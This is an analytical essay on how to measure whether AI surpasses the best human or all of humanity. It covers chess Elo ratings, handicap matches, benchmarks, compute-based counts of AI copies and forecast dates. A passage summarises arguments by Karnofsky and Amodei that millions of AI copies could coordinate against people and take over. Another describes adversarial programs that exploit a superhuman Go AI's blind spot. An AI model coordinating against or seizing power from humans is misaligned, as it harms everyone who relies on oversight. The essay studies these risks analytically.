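Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the program Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and at 3829 in a variant with fewer starting positions. Subtracting Carlsen's rating gives an apparent lead of 1,289 or 1,025 points, which means odds of about 1,700 to 1 or 370 to 1.

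Neither subtraction is valid, because people earn their ratings against people and engines earn theirs against engines. As Stockfish's developers explain, game results determine only the differences between ratings, so every list needs a reference player whose rating someone has fixed. Lists with different reference players aren't comparable. Pohl (2026), who runs a rating list for engines, calls the units "Celo", for computer Elo, so that people don't read them as human ratings.

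A direct match would take a very long time. If the true gap is 1,000 points, the human champion should score about 0.3%, equivalent to one draw every 160 games, so ten draws would take around 1,600 games.

Extra thinking time offers an indirect way to measure the margin. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019, found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 242 more Elo points. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, or about 730 points, so the champion would have scored about 1.5% against Stockfish 11 on equal time.

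The estimate that a thousandfold increase in thinking time is worth 730 Elo points may be too high, because extra time helps less as an engine gets stronger. In Rebel's *time odds matches*, the engine Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55 points when its time doubled from one second to two, but only 34 when it doubled from eight to sixteen. At 34 to 55 points per doubling, a thousandfold increase (about ten doublings) would be worth 340 to 550 points.

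This uncertainty matters for the AI Futures Project's factor-of-two rule for ASI. If the median professional is rated 2500, the usual minimum for a grandmaster, Carlsen leads the median by 304 points, so an engine would have to lead Carlsen by twice that, or 608 points. Stockfish 11 would have passed if its lead was 730 points and failed if it was 550. Stockfish is much stronger now, so it probably passes, but nobody has measured its current lead.

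### Playing without a queen or a rook

Handicaps make the contest close enough to measure. Several independent programmers have adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero to start games with pieces missing. For example, in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the engine played 31 games without one of its rooks, against opponents with an average rating of 2166 who each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. That score of 71% corresponds to a rating lead of 155, so the engine performed like a player rated 2321.

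Winning from a rook ahead required almost perfect play. Every player who beat the engine had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by a stronger program, and some players with 90% to 92% lost.

Other handicap matches, mostly much faster, pitted the engine against the world's best players:

| Engine's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen, in exchange for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14 to 20 |
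| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14 to 2 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |

Xiong's result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), a prize challenge in which no other titled player had a winning score. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports both of Nakamura's matches, as well as an even faster match that Nakamura drew with the engine playing without a queen.

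People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang had no wins, four draws and six losses in the fastest games, but one win and three draws in the other four. Benjamin then played the engine at classical speed, again with an extra knight, and was leading 4 to 3 with one game left, according to a forum post by Kaufman that Blass quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

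Leela Chess Zero estimates that, in rook-odds games, humans play about 600 points better at the slowest of these speeds than at the fastest. In a 60-move game, each player gets about 5 minutes at the fast speed and 120 at the slow one, a difference of between four and five doublings. People therefore gain about 130 points per doubling, more than twice what Komodo Dragon gained. The margin between the best engine and the best human shrinks as both get more time, so no single number describes it.

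According to the report on the Jerusalem tournament, the engine playing at classical speed would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, or about 2600 if it started without a knight. Carlsen is rated 204 points above 2600 and would be expected to score 76% with an extra knight. So with hours to think, the best human needs less than a knight's advantage to draw level with this engine. That handicap is easier to interpret than a gap of 1,000 Elo points that nobody can check.

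### Why the gap stops growing

Two very strong engines mostly draw with each other. Stockfish's developers give the example of a 100-game match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, a lead of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the winner would have 19 wins in 21 games and a lead of about 390 points.

Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, and that an engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. It scores 45%, which puts it 35 Elo points behind that player. No amount of extra computing power can gain it more than those 35 points, as measured against that opponent.

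Testers can raise the ceiling on measured rating gaps by changing the openings and the scoring. Pohl starts games from openings that favour White, so that only about half end in draws, whereas top engines draw nearly all their games from balanced positions. Each pair of engines plays each opening twice, once with each colour. Scored game by game, the strongest of the 16 engines leads the weakest by 209 points. When Pohl scores the same 120,000 games in pairs, treating each pair as a single contest, the lead becomes 519 points. The size of the lead also depends on the scoring method in newer results. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is at most 44 points stronger than version 18 but wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses.

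Any test with a maximum score has a similar ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on a measure with an upper limit, a model trained on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially, because both approach the limit. On many measures without a limit, the gap between them persists or grows.

The same ability can often be measured by either accuracy or Elo. If an expert gets 99% of diagnoses right and an AI gets 99.9%, their accuracy differs by only 0.9 percentage points, but the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes. The Elo formula converts this difference to a gap of about 400 points. Which measure is right depends on what people need. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so once models are nearly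 always right, better ones hardly help. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and keeps benefiting as models improve.

The margin a definition requires can therefore be larger than a task allows. If the median trained person would reach a chess rating of only 1800, the AI Futures Project's rule would require an engine about 2,000 points above Carlsen. Even perfect play may not reach that rating, in which case no AI could be superintelligent at chess by that rule.

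### A superhuman Go program that amateurs could beat

A high rating predicts results against typical opponents. It doesn't guarantee a win against an opponent who is looking for a weakness.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker could learn from repeated games against KataGo, while KataGo stayed fixed. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones.

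Elo ratings can't represent a cycle of wins like the one in rock, paper, scissors. An attacker that scores 97% against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it, and amateurs who beat the attacker should be rated higher still, yet KataGo easily beats those amateurs. Elo assumes that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, which is false here.

People could also use the trick. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. A world champion playing normal Go would have expected to lose nearly all of them. Researchers have tried defences including training on the trap and changing the program's architecture. These stopped some known attacks, but in a 2024 follow-up, newly trained attackers beat every defence tested.

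KataGo complicates any claim that an AI has passed the humanity baseline. Its rating was higher than any living player's, but one group found a weakness with a computer search, and anyone who learned the method could then win. Humanity's best result against KataGo was therefore much better than the best player's, for reasons that had little to do with skill at Go. How much this matters for more general systems depends on how many such weaknesses they have and whether people get enough attempts to find them.

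### Ratings for ordinary work

The Elo formula needs only pairs of competitors and a verdict on each pair, so researchers have applied it to chatbots and office work.

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where users type a request, see two anonymous models' answers side by side, and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale. No human competes, so the ratings show how far one model is ahead of another but not how either compares with a person. The ratings also measure what voters like. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version it released to the public ranked about thirtieth.

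GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares AI models with human professionals. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, produced real pieces of work such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Others in the same occupation then compared each piece with an AI's version without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI had reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

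If ties counted as wins, those figures would put Opus 4.1 about 17 points behind the professionals and GPT-5.4 about 275 points ahead. Ties should count as half a win, which would lower both models' ratings. Even a 275-point lead is only roughly Carlsen's lead over an ordinary grandmaster, and it is measured against one experienced professional rather than the best in the field. GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses an AI judge to give models Elo ratings relative to one another, so it doesn't measure their lead over people.

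On the Remote Labor Index, the same conversion turns the best agent's 2.5% at launch into a deficit of about 640 points, and Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% into one of about 60, a gain of about 580 points in thirteen months. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average between 1957 and 2019, and at that rate 580 points would take about fifteen years. The two gains would be comparable, however, only if a point meant the same in both fields.

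### What has to be true for a point to mean the same thing?

Elo ratings need many repeated contests to be precise. After 100 evenly matched games, the 95% margin of error on a rating difference is about 70 points either way, and Stockfish's developers typically need tens of thousands of games to compare top engines. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis can happen only once, so it can't produce a rating.

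Luck must also play little part in the results. If a coin toss decided half of all contests, a player who won all the others would score 75%, a lead of 191 Elo points. Nobody could lead by more, however skilled, so that lead would represent a far larger difference in skill than it does in chess.

Judges' mistakes limit the Elo lead a model can show, just as luck does. In GDPval, two human graders agreed about 71% of the time. If each independently picked the better piece of work with the same probability, that probability would be about 82%. Even a model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of comparisons, a lead of about 270 points. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores ties and graders should make fewer mistakes when one piece is obviously better. But GPT-5.4's 83% is close enough to this limit to suggest that the test may soon be unable to measure further improvement.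 Human judges of research proposals are right an estimated 77% of the time in *TASTE*, which would limit the lead to 210 points.

Finally, the test must leave enough room above the best human's score to measure the AI's lead. Programming contests meet the other conditions well, since they are frequent and a computer checks the answers. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems under the contest's rules, and the best human team solved eleven. Because the models solved every problem, we can't tell from this result how far ahead they were.

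These are rough judgements of how well various fields meet the conditions:

| Field | Repeated contests | Clear winner | Influence of luck | Room above the best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Small | A lot, until most games are draws |
| Programming contests | Yes | Yes | Small | None once AI solves every problem |
| Forecasting | Yes | Yes, but only after the event | Large | Possibly very little |
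| Freelance and office work | Yes | Depends on the judges | Moderate | Unknown |
| Choosing research directions | Few | Not for years | Large | Probably a lot |
| Running a company or a war | No two are alike | Often disputed | Large | Probably a lot |

Elo ratings work best for the fields in the top two rows of the table and worst for those in the bottom two, where a superintelligence would matter most. An AI could be far better than any human at choosing research directions and still have only a small rating lead, because the judges couldn't reliably see the difference.

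One way around the lack of opponents is to treat each problem as an opponent. An AI wins by solving the problem, and a problem that strong solvers get wrong receives a high rating. Statisticians call this item response theory, and Fogelson and colleagues describe an index that uses it to rate AI models on a single scale across many benchmarks. The method works well as long as some people or models solve each problem. If nobody has ever solved a problem, its rating could be anything above the best solver's, so the scale ends at the level where measuring superintelligence would begin.

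### Handicaps outside games

The handicap method is easier to apply to other fields than the rating. An evaluator can ask how much of an advantage people need to match an AI, rather than how often the AI wins. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of computing time already does this, and Genewein and colleagues' speed requirement is also a time handicap.

Measuring how much extra time an expert needs to match an AI avoids the ceiling on win rates. An AI that always beats the expert narrowly and one that always wins by a wide margin have the same win rate, but the expert might need two days to match the first and two months to match the second. The evaluator still needs judges to tell when the results are equal. Some gaps also can't be measured in time. A novice with a century to think might never match a grandmaster, and extra years don't help with a forecast that is due tomorrow.

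People outside the field at least understand time and money as units. A regulator would learn more from the claim that a system can match in one hour what a team of five lawyers does in a month than from a lead of 600 points, and somebody could test that claim.

### Can a group have a rating?

The Elo formula rates players by their results, so a player can be a group as well as one person. A programming team of three can have a rating, and so can a crowd that votes on chess moves, as one did against Kasparov in 1999.

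The crowds in the chess matches described earlier have scored half a point in five games against leading players. That 10% score would put them about 380 Elo points below their opponents. If they had drawn one more game, the gap would be 240 points. Neither figure is a proper rating, because the crowds had different members, advisers and rules each time and so weren't really the same player.

Humanity as a whole has no results at all, and its rating would also depend on how long it had to organise itself.

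To convert an Elo lead over the best individual into a lead over humanity, we need to know how much a group gains as it grows. Going from one person to eight billion takes about 33 doublings, so each doubling would have to add only about 24 points to make up an 800-point deficit. That is less than Komodo Dragon gained from its last doubling of thinking time. In chess, crowds of tens of thousands seem to play no better than the best player, so humanity would probably remain far behind. On a project that divides easily into parts, each doubling could add far more than 24 points.

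## Could many copies of an expert-level AI outperform all of humanity?

Suppose an AI only matches the top expert in each field. With enough chips, its owner could run millions of copies at once, each faster than a human brain. Together, the copies might outperform humanity as a whole, especially on work that divides easily, where groups gain most over their best member.

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. At ten thousand times the speed of a brain, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, none of which has to be better than a human mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Running more copies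 of an expert-level AI, and running them faster, adds numbers and speed but not quality.

### Karnofsky's and Amodei's arguments

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the best-known argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He assumes an AI that is no cleverer than people but can do anything a person working remotely can do. Because training such a system takes far more computing than running it, he estimates that the developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to use chips more efficiently, so there might soon be billions of them. He asks readers who doubt that software without bodies could be dangerous to imagine a planet of highly skilled people,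 as numerous as us, attacking civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky's conclusion is about winning a conflict, which is an easier test than the humanity baseline. A population of AIs could defeat humanity by exploiting a single weakness and still do worse than humanity at most tasks. He also assumes that the copies would coordinate with one another against people.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from his earlier essay as 50 million AIs, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Together they would take as many cognitive actions as 500 million people, and he thinks they would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they tried. But because each of them is also better than any individual human, his argument doesn't show what copies that only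 match experts could do.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum thread about Amodei's essay, thinks he is too cautious. The commenter sees no reason why AIs should stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, rather than becoming radically smarter, faster and more numerous. If the commenter is right, expert-level copies would be a brief stage, and a better model might pass the humanity baseline before they did.

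### How many copies could today's chips run?

A rough count needs the number of chips and the computing that an hour of expert work takes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A newsletter writer, caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 does an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. The calculation then has three steps:

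1. Assume that all 20 million chips run copies and do nothing else.
2. At half a chip-hour for each hour of work, they do 40 million hours of expert work every hour.
3. Copies can work 168 hours a week and people work about 40, so this equals the labour of 168 million full-time experts.

caseymilkweed puts the number of human knowledge workers at roughly a billion, about six times as many. But most knowledge workers don't do research, and UNESCO counted only 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in the world in 2018. The copies would outnumber them 19 to 1.

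Each assumption could be wrong by a lot:

| Change to the assumptions | Full-time expert equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 168 million |
| Half the chips train models and run experiments | 84 million |
| An AI at expert level on every task needs ten times as much computing | 17 million |
| Both of these | 8 million |
| The number of chips quadruples | 670 million |

The last row is realistic because OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. None of the totals reaches a billion.

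Other estimates fall in the same range when converted to the same units. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimate that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives 6.8 million for the whole world, but each writes about 75 words a second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, so 75 words a second is about 7.5 times human speed. At that rate, the 6.8 million would do as much thinking as about 51 million people.

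Karnofsky's shortcut, which estimates the number of copies from the computing used in training, gives a much lower figure for today's models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so if a copy needs half an H100, 10^26 operations would run about 6,300 copies for a year, not several hundred million. The shortcut fails because a company now owns far more chips than it needs to train any one model, so counting chips is the better method.

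The owner can also choose between more copies and faster ones. Suppose the same chips can run either 100 million copies at human speed or 10 million at ten times human speed. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the faster group produces about three times as much, because extra speed, like extra years, doesn't have the diminishing returns of extra people. Running a model faster usually uses the chips less efficiently, which would reduce this advantage.

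### How fast could the number grow?

The number of copies depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in chips grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these trends increase effective compute by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If that rate held for ten years, there could be ten billion copies for every one running today, more than the number of people alive.

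The investment trend can't last that long. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI computing, and $300 billion growing 2.5-fold a year would exceed the world economy's current annual output within seven years. Even if investment stopped growing, the other two trends would still give 4.5-fold growth a year.

Anthropic's recent account of its own models suggests that Genewein and colleagues' estimate for algorithms, a factor of 3, is too low. They estimate that chips and money together contribute more, a factor of 3.75, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude have typically been too high, so some of the progress that outsiders credited to computing must have come from algorithms. This fits better with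 another estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, in which algorithms become six times as efficient each year. But Kaplan is describing how models became more capable, and the number of copies grows only if a model of fixed ability also needs less computing to run.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress. They trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later stages of training and any methods or data that companies keep secret.

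| Assumptions | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Genewein and colleagues, before rounding | 11.25 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold | 22.5 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5 | 3 million |
| Investment stops growing and algorithms improve 1.9-fold | 2.8 | 30,000 |

Growing from 168 million expert equivalents to eight billion is a 48-fold increase, which would take under four years at even the slowest of these rates. A chip shortage could delay the point at which copies outnumber people, but probably not for long. Eight billion copies would not necessarily outperform eight billion people.

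### What copies have that people lack

Training a surgeon takes decades, and the next surgeon has to start from nothing. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's owner can train one AI specialist and then copy it, including its memory, as many times as demand requires. When demand falls, the owner can stop the copies and restart them later without losing anything.

Identical copies can also learn directly from one another's experience by pooling the adjustments each would make to its weights after learning something, whereas people have to put what they learned into words, which others may misunderstand. This could remove much of the work of coordination. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee without layers of managers.

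### What copies lack

Copies of an AI vary little, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If three people each misjudge a situation 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong at once only 0.8% of the time. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on Hanabi, a card game in which teammates have to work out what the others know. Copies of one model were all wrong at once far more often than they would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

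Using different models instead of copies of one model helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave a multiple-choice test to 15 models. When models got the same question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not always select it. Variety may also shrink as AI improves, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

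Copies also can't speed up physical processes. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists the speed of the outside world among the limits on his country of geniuses, along with missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where extra pilots are little use if there are no more planes. If a ten-year project includes four years of waiting for experiments that must happen one after another, no number of copies can finish it more than 2.5 times as fast. Humanity would face the same wait, so both might finish such a project at nearly the same time.

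Forecasts of very fast progress therefore depend on how much waiting AI can avoid. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Fitting a century into four years means going 25 times as fast, which is impossible if more than four years of that century are unavoidable waiting periods that can't overlap.

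Amodei thinks that biology has less of this waiting than biologists believe. Scientists knew of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. But he also notes that a tiny number of people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that ability matters more than headcount. Millions of copies would speed up biology in this way only if they matched those few people, not the average biologist.

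### Do teams of AI agents beat single agents?

Teams of AI agents do best when a computer can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on twelve long tasks that a computer could score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and translating a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. In one setup, 100 copies worked alone and only the best result counted. In another, the copies formed ten teams of ten, and each team shared notes on a forum. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof task, the best lone copy scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

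Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 copies on four tasks. It did worse than ten teams of ten on all four, and on two of them it also did worse than the best of 100 copies working alone. Adding a manager to assign the work also lowered the scores.

The same experiment tested whether many copies of the small model can replace a better model. For the price of five runs of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, teams of the small model did better on only four of eight tasks, even with a perfect judge to pick out the best result.

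Making more attempts soon brings smaller gains. Fifty copies working independently achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 100 million attempts would be only about twice as far above the average attempt as the best of 100.

Without a reliable judge, the gains from adding copies mostly disappear. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied Steiner's categories to teams of up to 30 copies, using 13 small open models. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54.4% of the time. But voting added almost nothing, because the most common answer stayed the same however many copies voted. Accuracy rose by about 26.5 points when copies could read one another's answers and revise their own, whether a copy had one teammate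 or 29. Much of that gain probably came from the chance to think again.

Averaging copies' estimates helped even less. The 13 models also answered questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, where getting the order of magnitude right is a good result. Copies of a model mostly shared its bias on each question, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate that if copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of any number of copies is only about as accurate as the average of 1.1 independent ones. A large human crowd with a correlation of 0.3 is about as accurate as three independent people. For the copies to match that crowd, each copy's typical error would have to be about 40% smaller than a person's.

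Teams can also fail to use their best member's knowledge. Pappu and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of language models fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of what the expert among them could do, even when they knew who the expert was. The agents compromised instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse.

Some of the reported advantage of teams comes from extra computing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a single agent with the same thinking budget as a team generally matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team given two to three times as much computing as a single agent only tied with it, and both completed 73.9% of a set of simulated household chores. Someone with millions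 of spare copies doesn't need to keep budgets equal, but the tie suggests that on some tasks extra copies add nothing, even with more computing.

These experiments used at most 100 agents, and often weak models, so they are poor evidence about how a million expert-level copies would organise themselves. But the problems they found, especially shared mistakes and the lack of a reliable judge, don't go away as the number of copies rises.

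### Where numbers are enough

The table assumes that each copy matches the top expert and that copies are at least as numerous as people:

| Kind of task | What more copies add | Would they outperform humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Output adds up, as in transcription | Output in proportion to their number | Yes |
| Many specialised steps must all succeed | An expert and several backups for every step | On quality, perhaps only a tie with humanity's best team, but they could run thousands of such projects at once |
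| One good answer is enough and a computer can check it | More attempts | Often, if each attempt has a fair chance |
| One good answer is enough but nobody can check it | Very little | No |
| Estimates average out | Almost nothing after the first few | Only if each copy is clearly more accurate than a human expert |
| Each step depends on the one before | Nothing, though faster copies help | Yes, if they run fast enough |
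| Experiments take a fixed time | Better use of the time between experiments | By a small margin at most |

Even on problems whose solutions a computer can check, running many copies helps only if each attempt has a large enough chance of success. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, 100 million independent copies will almost certainly find it. If the chance is one in a trillion, there is a 99.99% chance that they will all fail. A model with a better chance on each attempt would then help more than any affordable number of copies.

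Millions of expert-level copies might be able to design a smarter successor. Bostrom argued that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. But the copies would need computing power for experiments as well as for themselves. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, a thousand times as many researchers with the same computing power for experiments make progress only about 45 times as fast. If the copies and the experiments share the same chips, progress is fastest when 55% of the chips run copies and 45% run experiments.

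## How much does the choice of baseline change the forecast date?

Elon Musk has given dates for both baselines, so his forecasts are the simplest test of how much the choice matters. In a March 2024 post on X, he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, about four years later. In an interview that spring, reported by TechRound, he put the first milestone "around the end of next year".

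Musk has since pushed both dates back by a year or two. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity around 2030 or 2031. The gap between the two dates is still three to five years. Musk, who owns an AI company, gave no calculation for this gap, and "smarter" could refer to almost any set of tasks, so his estimate is a guess.

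Most other forecasters who give dates for two thresholds change more than the baseline between them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 ever since 1999, as the AI Futures Project notes, and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives 2045 for the "singularity". The 16 years between those dates overstate the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, because Kurzweil expected the machines built in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In the same book, he expected the computers built each year in the early 2030s to have roughly the raw processing power of all human brains. By that measure, he put only a few years between matching one human and matching all of humanity, and most of the 16 years is the time needed to go far beyond humanity.

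Scott Alexander dates three bars in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The lowest is AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives it a 50% chance by 2034. The next is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, although a different AI may win in each field. His highest bar is an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own labs and factories. He estimates how long after AGI each of the higher bars will fall:

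| Bar | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| A century of technology in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander's highest bar requires an AI to develop technology a hundred times as fast as all of humanity would, so its baseline is humanity as a whole, though only in technology. His medians for the two bars are six years apart, and an AI that only matched humanity's pace would presumably arrive sooner than one that met the highest bar.

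Subtracting medians is only a rough method, because the median gap between two events can differ from the gap between their median dates. For example, adding ten years to Alexander's 2034 gives 2044, but in the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the century-a-year AI in the late 2030s. His medians are well after the most likely dates because his distributions have long tails towards later dates.

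### How the AI Futures Project dates its milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, and its two general ones both use individual experts as the baseline. TED-AI has to match the top experts and ASI has to be well ahead of them, so the time between the two measures how long AI takes to go from matching the best individuals to being well ahead of them. It doesn't measure when AI will outperform a large organisation or everyone alive.

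In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive within a year of AI fully automating coding, and a 60% chance within three years. The AI Futures Project's model, using Lifland's estimates, gave 26% and 43%. His forecasts were higher mainly because the model leaves out AI that speeds up the design and production of chips, and AI that automates the rest of the economy.

The scenario *AI 2027* covers the same progression, from full coding automation to superintelligence, in one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that real progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the progression would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July the estimate was closer to 75%, which gives 16 months.

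The project's forecasters disagree on dates. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their medians for full coding automation in August 2026 were November 2027 (Daniel Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). They differ mostly on how late it could happen. All three gave at least a 10% chance by mid-2027, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030 and Lifland only by October 2070. These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by a government or company would make them later.

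A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes Kokotajlo's August median for TED-AI as November 2028, exactly a year after his median for coding. The gap was also about a year in January and April, though both dates were different. Lifland's was about three years in both months. Like Musk, they have revised their dates but kept about the same gap, which suggests that forecasters have fairly fixed views of how quickly one milestone leads to the next.

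| Forecaster | Lower bar | Higher bar | Delay | What changes between the bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | Any single human, 2025 | All humans combined, 2029 | 4 years | Baseline |
| Musk, January 2026 | Any single human, 2026 or 2027 | All of humanity, 2030 or 2031 | 3 to 5 years | Baseline |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI, 2029 | A billion times all human intelligence, 2045 | 16 years | Baseline and margin |
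| Alexander | Top geniuses in 90% of fields, 4 years after AGI | A century of technology in a year, 10 years after AGI | 6 years | Baseline and margin |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Full coding automation, November 2027 | TED-AI, November 2028 | 1 year | Mostly breadth |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Full coding automation, mid-2030 | TED-AI, about mid-2033 | 3 years | Mostly breadth |

Only Musk's two rows isolate the baseline.

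### Which bar do the latest forecasts use?

Forecast dates moved much earlier in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by then.

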